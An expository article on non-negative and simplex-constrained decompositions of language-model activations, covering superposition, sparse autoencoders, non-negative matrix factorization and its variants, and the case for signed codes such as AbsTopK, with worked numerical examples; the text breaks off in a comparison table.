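# Non-negative and simplex-constrained decompositions of neural network activations

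## Activations, dictionaries and coefficients

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network has learned, often begin by rewriting this list as a weighted sum of simpler vectors, hoping that each vector stands for something a person can name. A non-negative decomposition requires every coefficient in the sum to be zero or greater, and a simplex-constrained decomposition also requires the coefficients to sum to one. These constraints affect which activations a given set of vectors can rebuild, and in how many ways.

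An *activation* is the vector x of d numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or a piece of one, so a sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty activations at every layer. The length d is 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

### Neurons and superposition

Each entry of the activation belongs to one unit, or neuron. Some neurons have a single meaning, but many are *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable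 patterns per neuron in another small language model, according to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Under this hypothesis, the model represents more features than the activation has dimensions, and gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, by the pigeonhole principle.

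In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

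Crowding has a price. Suppose the features have strengths sᵢ and unit-length directions wᵢ, and one reads off a strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. The result, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out in full, is

⟨wᵢ, x⟩ = sᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ sⱼ, summed over the other features j.

The second term is interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and as −0.81 on the two directions further away. A nonlinear step that discards negative and small values can remove this interference if few features are active at once. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for features. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

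Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

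It is also unclear whether every feature is a direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activations of Llama-3.1-8B for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours, and found curved shapes instead of the straight rays expected under the hypothesis. Moving an activation along those curves changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curvature. The sum-of-directions picture is best treated as an approximation that fits some features better than others.

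### A weighted sum of atoms

If activations are sums of feature directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large collection of activations. The model is

x ≈ Dz + b = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

The matrix D is the *dictionary*, and its m columns d₁, …, dₘ are the *atoms*, each a candidate feature. The vector z is the *code*, and its entries, the *coefficients*, give the amount of each atom in this activation. The offset b is the same for every activation. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions (m > d) is *overcomplete*, and superposition is the reason to use one.

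Three atoms in a plane are enough to show what goes wrong. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707), where 0.707 stands for 1/√2 so that all three have length 1, and let the activation be x = (2, 1). The offset is zero in this example, which frees the letter b for an atom. Now choose any number t as the coefficient of c. Atom c then supplies t/√2 to both coordinates, and a and b make up the difference:

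z = (2 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t).

Every t rebuilds x exactly. A few of the possibilities:

| t | coefficients of a, b, c | non-zero coefficients | sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (2.71, 1.71, −1) | 3 | 5.41 |
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | (1.29, 0.29, 1) | 3 | 2.59 |
| √2 | (1, 0, 1.41) | 2 | 2.41 |
| 2√2 | (0, −1, 2.83) | 2 | 3.83 |

This activation can be described as two parts a and one part b, or as one part a and a bit more than one part c. If the atoms stood for different concepts, these would be different accounts of what the network is representing, and x alone cannot determine which is right. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) begins with the general problem that a full-rank system with fewer equations than unknowns has infinitely many solutions. The problem is much worse at realistic sizes.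 In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 131,072 atoms on the 4,096-entry activations of Llama-3-8B. With a full-rank dictionary of that size, the exact codes for a single activation have 126,976 free parameters, compared with one in the example, so a further criterion is needed to choose among them.

### Counting and penalising coefficients

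The usual tie-breaker is sparsity, a preference for codes with few non-zero coefficients. The last two columns of the table give its two standard measures. The *l0 count*, ‖z‖₀, is the number of non-zero coefficients. The *l1 norm*, ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |zₘ|, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which for a non-negative code is the sum of the coefficients.

The l0 count and the l1 norm can rank codes differently. No code for x = (2, 1) has an l0 count of one, because x does not lie on the line of any of the three atoms. Three codes have a count of two, and of these (1, 0, 1.41) has the smallest l1 norm. This result depends on the lengths of the atoms. If c were half as long, its coefficient would have to double, and (2, 1, 0) would have the smallest l1 norm instead.

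The l0 count is closer to what researchers mean by sparse, but it is awkward to minimise. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, and the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere: lowering a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves it unchanged, so gradient descent gets no hint about which way to go. The l1 norm falls steadily as a coefficient shrinks. *Dictionary learning* therefore commonly minimises, over the dictionary, the offset and all the codes together, the average over activations of

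‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every atom of length 1.

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction, the second encourages sparsity, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The condition on length is needed because otherwise one could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies this objective with the added condition z ≥ 0, which he calls "a common but non-essential choice" reflecting the idea that a component should contribute in one direction.

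The penalty also distorts the coefficients slightly. If x is twice some atom and only that atom is used, the objective becomes (2 − z)² + λz, which is minimized at z = 2 − λ/2 instead of z = 2. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even with a fixed dictionary, several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well unless the dictionary meets extra conditions.

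### The sparse autoencoder

Classical dictionary learning searches for a code separately for each activation, which becomes slow when there are billions of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the search with a formula. It is a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes the code and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + e), x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder matrix E has one row per atom, so E(x − b) gives every atom a score. The vector e shifts the scores, and ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. Training adjusts D, E, b and e by gradient descent to lower the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

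*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a different rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This caps the l0 count at k, so the l1 penalty is no longer needed and the shrinkage it causes is avoided. Unlike ReLU, TopK alone does not guarantee a non-negative code, but for reasonable values of k the largest scores are almost always positive, and the paper's implementation also applies a ReLU to ensure non-negativity.

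An encoder of this kind scores each atom without subtracting what the other atoms have already explained. In the example, if E is the transpose of D, which is how Gao and colleagues initialise their encoder, the scores of a, b and c for x = (2, 1) are 2, 1 and 2.12. With k = 1 the SAE keeps only c and rebuilds (1.5, 1.5), a fair approximation. With k = 2 it keeps c and a and rebuilds (3.5, 1.5), which is worse, because the two atoms overlap and both scores count the overlap. Training has to find encoder weights that correct for this double counting.

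Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger search methods partly because it is fast and partly because a very powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot extract with its simple layers. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. About 7% of those 16 million atoms were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating on any input. Without countermeasures, the share reached 90% in some of their runs, so a dictionary's nominal size can overstate the number of atoms in use.

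### Span, cone and convex hull

A constraint on the code is also a constraint on what the dictionary can rebuild. Three cases matter here.

| constraint on z | set of allowed codes | set of vectors Dz |
|---|---|---|
| none | all of m-dimensional space | span |
| every coefficient ≥ 0 | positive orthant | cone |
| every coefficient ≥ 0, and the sum equals 1 | simplex | convex hull |

The span of the atoms a, b and c is the whole plane. Their cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are zero or more. Their convex hull is a thin triangle with corners at the three atoms. A non-zero offset would shift all three sets without changing their shape.

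The activation (2, 1) lies in both the span and the cone. The activation (2, −1) lies only in the span, because adding non-negative multiples of a, b and c cannot produce a negative coordinate. The convex hull contains neither. The closest point to (2, 1) that a simplex code can reach is about (0.79, 0.50). A weighted average of vectors of length 1 can never be longer than 1, and (2, 1) has length 2.24, so a method that uses simplex codes needs longer atoms or a separate way to represent scale.

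Removing atom c leaves the cone unchanged, because c already lies in the cone generated by a and b. For the cone, including c only adds the extra codes in the table. Removing c does, however, shrink the convex hull from a triangle to the line segment from a to b.

SAEs with ReLU or TopK belong in the second row, as does non-negative matrix factorization, an older method. Bhalla and colleagues describe an SAE's reconstructions as lying in a sparse non-negative span. The sparsity requirement excludes much of the full non-negative span. If only one coefficient may be non-zero, the example's dictionary can produce only points on three rays from the origin.

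### Sparse, additive, interpretable

Researchers who decompose activations generally want codes that are sparse, additive and interpretable. A code is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero, additive if no atom cancels what another contributes, and interpretable if one can say what each coefficient means. For Bricken and colleagues, interpretability requires that one can describe the inputs on which an atom is active, that the atom's effect on later layers matches that description, and that the atoms together account for a good part of what the layer does.

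The table shows that sparsity and additivity, though easily confused, are separate properties. The code (0, −1, 2.83) is sparse, but it is not additive because it subtracts b to offset an excess of c. The code (1.29, 0.29, 1) is additive even though it uses every atom.

The numbers in a code are not enough to establish that it is interpretable. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could keep an atom for every possible activation. Such an autoencoder would explain nothing, even though its codes would be additive and maximally sparse and its reconstructions would be perfect.

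Less extreme failures occur in practice. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 entries each from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time and always with positive coefficients. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, so the failure is not inevitable.

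On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose atoms or encoder were held at or near random values. The trained SAEs scored 0.90 on an automated interpretability test, and the random versions scored 0.87. One of these versions was only partly random, because its atoms could drift to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, which left about a third of their squared length free to adapt. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. At the least, a good automated score is poor evidence that a sparse non-negative code has found the model's own features.

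Some atoms are interpretable even though their coefficients are non-zero on a large share of inputs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied such atoms in SAEs in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, and found that some track position in the text and others track part of speech.

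## Non-negative coefficients and additive parts

The hope that non-negative coefficients make a decomposition interpretable predates sparse autoencoders. Its best-known form comes from 1999 work on photographs of faces. The argument was that a whole is the sum of its parts, so a method that can only add should find those parts. This argument fits the original method better than it fits most methods now used on neural networks, because their atoms can have negative entries.

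### Non-negative matrix factorization

Collect n data vectors of length d as the columns of a matrix X. *Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) takes an X without negative entries and looks for a dictionary D and a matrix of codes Z, with one column per data vector, such that

X ≈ DZ, with every entry of D and Z zero or greater.

There is no offset, and the number of atoms is usually smaller than d, so NMF compresses the data where an SAE expands it. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, minimise the squared error ‖X − DZ‖² by improving Z and D in turn:

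Zₖᵢ ← Zₖᵢ × (DᵀX)ₖᵢ / (DᵀDZ)ₖᵢ

Dⱼₖ ← Dⱼₖ × (XZᵀ)ⱼₖ / (DZZᵀ)ⱼₖ

Here Zₖᵢ is the coefficient of atom k in data vector i, and Dⱼₖ is entry j of atom k. In the rule for Z, the numerator measures how well the atom matches the data vector, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. The ratio exceeds one and the coefficient grows when the reconstruction has too little of the atom, and the coefficient shrinks when it has too much. When the reconstruction is perfect, every ratio is one and the updates change nothing.

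The rule is gradient descent with an unusual choice of step size. An ordinary step would be

Zₖᵢ ← Zₖᵢ + η (DᵀX − DᵀDZ)ₖᵢ,

and with a fixed η it can carry a small coefficient past zero. Lee and Seung instead give every entry its own step size, η = Zₖᵢ / (DᵀDZ)ₖᵢ. After this substitution the first Zₖᵢ cancels and only the multiplicative rule remains. The entries of D, X and Z are all non-negative, so the numerator and denominator are sums of products of non-negative numbers. Multiplying a non-negative entry by their ratio cannot make it negative. *Audible Networks* (2025), which applies non-negative autoencoders to sound, calls this the most popular way to enforce the constraint. It has one side effect: an entry that is exactly zero stays zero, so the procedure has to start from positive values.

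We can apply the rule to the atoms from the earlier example, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707), keeping them fixed. For x = (2, 1), the starting code (1, 1, 1) rebuilds (1.71, 1.71). The three ratios are 1.17, 0.59 and 0.88, so one update gives the code (1.17, 0.59, 0.88) and reduces the squared error from 0.59 to 0.09. Further updates approach (1.40, 0.40, 0.85), which rebuilds x exactly and uses all three atoms. The rule does not favour the two-atom codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1.41), and a different starting point would generally lead to a different code.

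Lee and Seung prove that the updates never increase the error. They construct a function that lies on or above the error everywhere and touches it at the current code, then show that each update moves to the minimum of that function. This does not guarantee the best factorization, because the error is convex in D alone and in Z alone but not in both together. The result can therefore depend on the starting point.

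### Three ways to factorize a face

In 1999 the same two researchers compared NMF with two established methods on 2,429 frontal photographs of faces. Each photograph was 19 × 19 pixels, or a vector of 361 brightness values, and each method used 49 atoms. Each atom also has 361 entries, so it can be displayed as a picture. All three methods approximate X by DZ and differ in their constraints.

| method | constraint | atoms found | how a face is rebuilt |
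|---|---|---|---|
| principal component analysis (PCA) | atoms perpendicular, coefficients uncorrelated, any signs | distorted whole faces | all atoms, with much cancellation |
| vector quantization | each code has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | prototypes of whole faces | one atom |
| NMF | no negative entries in atoms or codes | pieces of faces, such as versions of a mouth or nose | several atoms added together |

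Each NMF atom was mostly empty outside one region of the face, and each photograph used only some of the atoms. NMF gave similarly readable results on word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles, with atoms that grouped related words. The word "lead" appeared in one atom with "copper" and "steel", and in another with "rules" and "law".

Language researchers then applied the idea to word meanings. Non-negative sparse embeddings describe each word by a few positive coefficients, computed from the contexts in which it occurs. To test whether a dimension makes sense, researchers can show people its highest-scoring words together with an intruder, a word that doesn't belong, and see whether they can pick it out.

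### Data with negative entries

NMF cannot reproduce negative entries in the data, because its atoms have only non-negative entries and so does every point in their cone. For example, the closest that atoms a and b can come to the activation (2, −1) is (2, 0). This is not a problem for neurons that end in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, but many other activations have negative entries. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) notes that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position separately, often take both positive and negative values.

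Adding a large enough constant to every entry removes the negative values, but it also changes the problem that the factorization solves, because it moves the data relative to the origin, where every cone has its tip. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) tried this in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, using the factorizations to group data vectors from a two-class data set called Wave. Accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.50, about the lowest score possible with two classes. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of activations.

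Ding and colleagues instead propose *semi-NMF*, which requires only the codes Z to be non-negative and lets the data X and atoms D have any signs. They derive it from k-means clustering, a form of vector quantization in which each data vector's atom is the average of its group. Semi-NMF generalizes k-means by allowing each code to have any non-negative values instead of a single 1.

For fixed codes, the best atoms follow from ordinary least squares: D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹. The codes need a new rule, because DᵀX may now have negative entries, and multiplying by a negative ratio would flip a coefficient's sign. Ding and colleagues split such a matrix M into M⁺, which keeps its positive entries, and M⁻, which keeps the absolute values of its negative ones. The update becomes

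Zₖᵢ ← Zₖᵢ × √( [(DᵀX)⁺ + (DᵀD)⁻Z]ₖᵢ / [(DᵀX)⁻ + (DᵀD)⁺Z]ₖᵢ ),

in which every term under the root is again non-negative.

Their other variant, *convex NMF*, also accepts data of either sign but requires each atom to be a weighted average of data vectors. Thus D = XW and X ≈ XWZ, where W is non-negative and each of its columns can be scaled to sum to one.

| method | data | atoms | coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
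| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | non-negative |
| semi-NMF | any sign | any sign | non-negative |
| convex NMF | any sign | weighted averages of data vectors | non-negative |
| SAE with ReLU | any sign | any sign | non-negative, computed by an encoder |

A small example from Ding and colleagues shows that the semi-NMF constraint may restrict a factorization very little. They factorized seven five-entry vectors with two atoms. The error was 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorization, 0.27944 for semi-NMF, and 0.30877 for convex NMF. Semi-NMF does so well because its atoms can point far apart. If the data vectors' approximations in the best-fitting plane all lie on one side of a line through the origin, two widely separated atoms can enclose them. Many such pairs would fit equally well, so the constraint on the coefficients does little to identify which pair is meaningful.

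Semi-NMF codes were not sparse either. Across seven data sets, 82% to 99.9% of their coefficients were non-zero, compared with 49% to 64% for convex NMF.

### The parts argument

Shafran and colleagues chose semi-NMF for language models partly because of the results on faces. They write that non-negativity encourages additive representations made of parts, which tend to be interpretable, and that semi-NMF keeps this advantage. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

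1. No coefficient can be negative.
2. Therefore nothing is subtracted: no atom removes what another has contributed.
3. Therefore each atom must be a part that is present in the data.
4. Therefore a person can interpret each atom.

The starting point is true by construction for every method in the table above. For NMF, the absence of subtraction is too. If x = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ and all the coefficients and atom entries are non-negative, then no contribution zₖdₖ can exceed x in any entry, because the other contributions cannot reduce the total. So an atom with a positive coefficient must be zero wherever x is zero. In this limited sense, the atom is contained in the data, up to reconstruction error.

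### Whole faces from non-negative atoms

Requiring an atom to be contained in a face is a weak constraint. It rules out a whole-face atom only if some photographs are black where that atom is bright, and most photographs of faces have few completely black pixels.

Non-negativity does not guarantee that the atoms will be parts, as vector quantization shows. Its atoms are averages of photographs, so they have no negative entries, and its codes consist of zeros and ones. It therefore satisfies every constraint of NMF, yet each of its atoms is an entire face. NMF found parts because adding up parts was a good way to fit those photographs with 49 atoms, and other data may favour other solutions. The 1999 paper cautions against expecting parts from every image collection, such as one showing objects from very different viewpoints.

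Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, tested NMF on two collections of face images. NMF again found parts in the first collection, which was the one used in 1999, but it found patterns covering the whole face in the second, the ORL database. The main explanation offered is that the ORL images were less carefully aligned. If mouths appear in different places, a fixed patch of pixels can't represent the mouth in every image.

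Hoyer's remedy was to demand sparseness explicitly. He measured the sparseness of a vector v with n entries as

(√n − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖v‖₂ is its ordinary length. The measure is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same absolute value. One can fix it for the entries of each atom, for the coefficients that each atom receives across the data set, or for both. After each gradient step, Hoyer's algorithm moves the vector to the nearest non-negative one with the required sparseness.

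On the ORL faces, raising the sparseness of the atoms to as much as 0.75 replaced the global patterns with local parts. When Hoyer instead set the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.8 on the well-aligned faces and did not constrain the sparseness of the atoms, the atoms changed from parts to whole faces, much as in vector quantization. When fewer atoms represent each photograph, each atom has to account for more of it.

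Sparse coefficients did help on small patches of natural images, which Hoyer had filtered and split into separate channels for positive and negative contrast. Plain NMF produced circular blobs on these patches, while a coefficient sparseness of 0.85 produced the oriented edges and lines that image researchers expect. He concludes that whether to make the coefficients or the atoms sparse depends on the application. For a doctor studying disease patterns, the coefficients should be sparse because most diseases are rare, but the atoms need not be, because one disease can cause many symptoms. SAEs similarly assume that few features are active at once and that each is spread over many neurons. This may well be the right assumption for superposition, but the ORL faces were split into noses and mouths under a different one, that the atoms are sparse. Shafran and colleagues come closer to that assumption,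 since they keep only the largest entries of each atom and set the others to zero.

### Cancellation between signed atoms

Once atoms may have negative entries, non-negative coefficients no longer prevent subtraction. Suppose a dictionary contains both an atom d and its opposite, −d. Then

3d + 2(−d) = d.

Both coefficients are positive, and the second atom cancels two thirds of the first atom's contribution. d has infinitely many such non-negative codes, with coefficients 1 + s and s for any s ≥ 0. Their l1 norm is 1 + 2s, so an l1 penalty selects s = 0, which eliminates the cancellation. Plain semi-NMF has no such penalty, so its objective has the same value for all of these codes.

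Sparsity does not always remove the problem, because atoms can oppose each other only partly. Take the earlier dictionary but replace c with its opposite, −c = (−0.707, −0.707). The activation (2, −1), which was out of reach for non-negative codes before, now has the code (3, 0, 1.41):

3 (1, 0) + 1.41 (−0.707, −0.707) = (2, −1).

Among the non-negative codes for this activation, (3, 0, 1.41) has both the fewest non-zero coefficients and the smallest l1 norm. Even in this code, atom a adds 3 to the first coordinate and −c subtracts 1. The first coordinate is therefore 2, so reading the coefficient of a as the amount of a present in the activation would overstate that amount.

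Non-negative combinations of these three atoms can reach every point of the plane. In d dimensions, d + 1 suitably chosen atoms are enough, one more than a dictionary would need if its coefficients could have either sign. The cone of an overcomplete dictionary may therefore contain every activation. In that case, an SAE's reconstructions are restricted only by how many atoms it can use at once.

Near-opposite atoms occur in trained SAEs. Sun and colleagues scored pairs of atoms by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder weights. Most of the frequently active atoms had a near-opposite partner, and those active on more than 30% of tokens typically scored above 0.9. The pattern held on both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two types of SAE. This is not direct evidence that the atoms cancel each other, however. If the encoder weights of two atoms are exact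 opposites, their inputs to the ReLU add up to the sum of their two shifts, so both can be active at once only if that sum is positive. These pairs look more like the positive and negative sides of a single quantity than like contributions that offset each other.

A non-negative coefficient also doesn't show whether an atom promotes or suppresses a concept. Shafran and colleagues added an atom's direction to a model's activations to see which concept it brought out in the text. They tried both the direction and its negative, because some features may suppress a concept.

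### Additive but not meaningful

With faces, it was easy to infer that the parts were interpretable because people could look at an atom and recognise a nose. An atom of a network's activations is a pattern across neurons, and it has no familiar name even if it is a part in the mathematical sense. The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) notes that it is often unclear what the supposedly interpretable features of NMF are and why they are useful, and considers how much they depend on noise and on the random start of the optimization.

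An additive decomposition can still divide things up differently from the way a person would. Suppose a network represents base64 text (data written as letters and digits) with a direction g, and adds a perpendicular direction h whenever the text consists of digits. A person might choose g as the atom for the general concept and h as the atom for the special case. With atoms of length 1, the activation g + h then has the code (1, 1) and an l1 norm of 2. If we keep g but replace h with the merged atom (g + h)/√2, the same activation needs only the merged atom, with a coefficient of 1.41, and the l1 norm for plain base64 text doesn't change. Both dictionaries are additive and exact, but the l1 penalty is lower for the one that has a separate atom for "digits in base64". Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no atom is active only when another one is. The absence of a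 hierarchy among the atoms of an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, directly tested how much a sparse additive code depends on meaningful atoms. They trained SAEs on vectors that two models compute from satellite imagery, one for each 10-metre pixel, and compared the atoms with maps of 20 groups of concepts such as water and cropland. For one of these models, AlphaEarth, 88% of the SAE's atoms matched at most one group, whereas the median entry of the original vectors matched 12. This is weak evidence that the SAE separated the vectors into meaningful parts, because most of its atoms matched no group, and an SAE with atoms fixed in random directions and only its encoder trained was similarly selective. Benson and colleagues attribute the selectivity to sparsity. Learning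 the atoms did improve the reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random atoms did.

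## Features with one direction or two

Some properties of a text, such as the amount of base64 it contains, can be zero or positive but never negative. Other properties, such as sentiment, seem to have two opposite ends with a neutral point between them. A network could represent such a property with an entire line through activation space, so that moving along a direction d makes the sentiment more positive and moving along −d makes it more negative.

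A feature with direction d is *one-sided* if the network represents it only on the half-line from zero along d, and *two-sided* if it uses the whole line. A non-negative coefficient suits a one-sided feature, but a non-negative code needs two atoms for a two-sided feature, one near d and another near −d. This splitting may be one source of the near-opposite atoms that Sun and colleagues found in trained SAEs. Researchers disagree about whether the splitting is a serious defect, and it is unclear how many features are two-sided.

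### Trading signs for atoms

A *signed code* is one whose coefficients may be negative. One can rewrite any signed code z over m atoms as a non-negative code over 2m atoms. Let z⁺ keep the positive coefficients and z⁻ the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then z = z⁺ − z⁻, and

Dz = Dz⁺ + (−D)z⁻.

The right-hand side uses the atoms of D and their opposites, all with non-negative coefficients. Each non-zero coefficient of z appears in exactly one of z⁺ and z⁻, so the l0 count and the l1 norm do not change. For example, with the atoms a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the activation (2, −1) has the signed code (2, −1). Over the four atoms a, b, −a and −b, its non-negative code is (2, 0, 0, 1).

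Subtracting the coefficient of each −d from the coefficient of d converts the non-negative code back to a signed one. This never adds a non-zero coefficient, and it removes at least one wherever both atoms of a pair were active. The two kinds of code can therefore rebuild exactly the same activations at every level of sparsity.

So a non-negative code can represent everything a signed code can, provided that the dictionary can grow. At a fixed dictionary size it can represent less, because for each choice of k active atoms, a signed code allows 2ᵏ patterns of signs and a non-negative code allows only one. How much this matters depends on how many features come in opposite pairs. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate that if a share p of the features do, a signed dictionary needs 1 − p/2 times as many atoms as a non-negative one, a saving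 of at most half. With 10,000 features, a tenth of them in pairs, a signed dictionary needs 9,500 atoms instead of 10,000.

Splitting also makes the dictionary harder to interpret. The axis appears as two entries, possibly thousands of places apart, and someone who labels or removes one may overlook the other.

### The case for signed codes

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negativity breaks up concepts such as male and female that belong on one axis. They begin by deriving the usual SAE encoders from sparse coding. Start with the code z = 0 and take one gradient step, of size 1, to reduce the reconstruction error ½‖x − Dz − b‖². This gives the scores u = Dᵀ(x − b). Then replace u with the code z that minimises

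½‖z − u‖² + λR(z),

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes. Different choices of R lead to different encoders:

| penalty | signs allowed | what happens to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | non-negative | subtract λ, then replace negative values with zero (ReLU) |
| l0 count | non-negative | keep scores of at least √(2λ) and drop the rest (JumpReLU) |
| at most k non-zeros | non-negative | keep the k largest scores, with a ReLU (TopK) |
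| at most k non-zeros | any | keep the k scores of largest magnitude, with their signs (AbsTopK) |

The threshold is √(2λ) because keeping a score u adds λ to the penalty, while dropping it adds u²/2 to the squared-distance term, and these amounts are equal when u = √(2λ). In an actual SAE, a trained encoder matrix and shift replace Dᵀ and −Dᵀb.

TopK and AbsTopK differ only when a score is strongly negative. If the scores are 3, −2.5 and 1 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5. The derivation shows that sparsity and non-negativity are separate choices. It produces both kinds of encoder, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

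Zhu and colleagues tested AbsTopK on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They trained SAEs with 16 times as many atoms as activation entries, and set k to about a tenth of the number of entries. AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. On six benchmark tests at two layers of each model, it scored highest in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven, but more than half of the wins were by 0.02 or less.

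AbsTopK's most consistent gains over TopK were in spurious correlation removal. In this test, a classifier learns to recognise professions from biased data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The experimenter then removes the atoms that encode gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy the classifier regains. AbsTopK scored 0.18 to 0.35 and TopK 0.14 to 0.27, and AbsTopK was ahead at all eight layers.

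Zhu and colleagues also used the atoms to steer models away from harmful answers. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. The score on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9, a slightly smaller drop than with the other two SAEs. A simpler method steers with the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. It needs labelled examples, but it did better than AbsTopK on HarmBench at three of the four layers tested. This experiment pushes a model in one direction only, so it is weak evidence on whether features are two-sided.

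More direct evidence comes from an atom whose coefficient is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A signed SAE can therefore learn such an atom, but one example is not enough to tell how common they are.

Comparing SAEs with the same number of atoms is also a problem because each AbsTopK atom can point both ways, which gives AbsTopK twice as many directions as TopK. Wieciech and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a signed SAE with 16,384 atoms and a non-negative one with 32,768. They used three kinds of activation from the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 atoms active per token, the share of variance explained differed by at most 0.022, and each SAE did better in three of the six settings.

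This looks like the two-to-one ratio of non-negative to signed atoms that the algebra predicts. However, at least a third of the non-negative SAE's atoms were dead in every setting, and more than 80% were dead in one setting, so it used far fewer than 32,768 atoms. The signed SAE kept a larger share of its atoms in use, which is a practical advantage but not evidence that features are two-sided.

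### A less favourable comparison

Nelson and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK using the same training procedure on artificial and real activations. Each activation had 768 entries, and each SAE had 4,096 atoms. They trained each SAE several times from different random starts, matched atoms across the resulting dictionaries, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs. An average of 1 means that every run found the same atoms, up to sign.

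| activations | error, TopK | error, AbsTopK | similarity, TopK | similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial, independent atoms | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| artificial, clustered atoms | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M (text) | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
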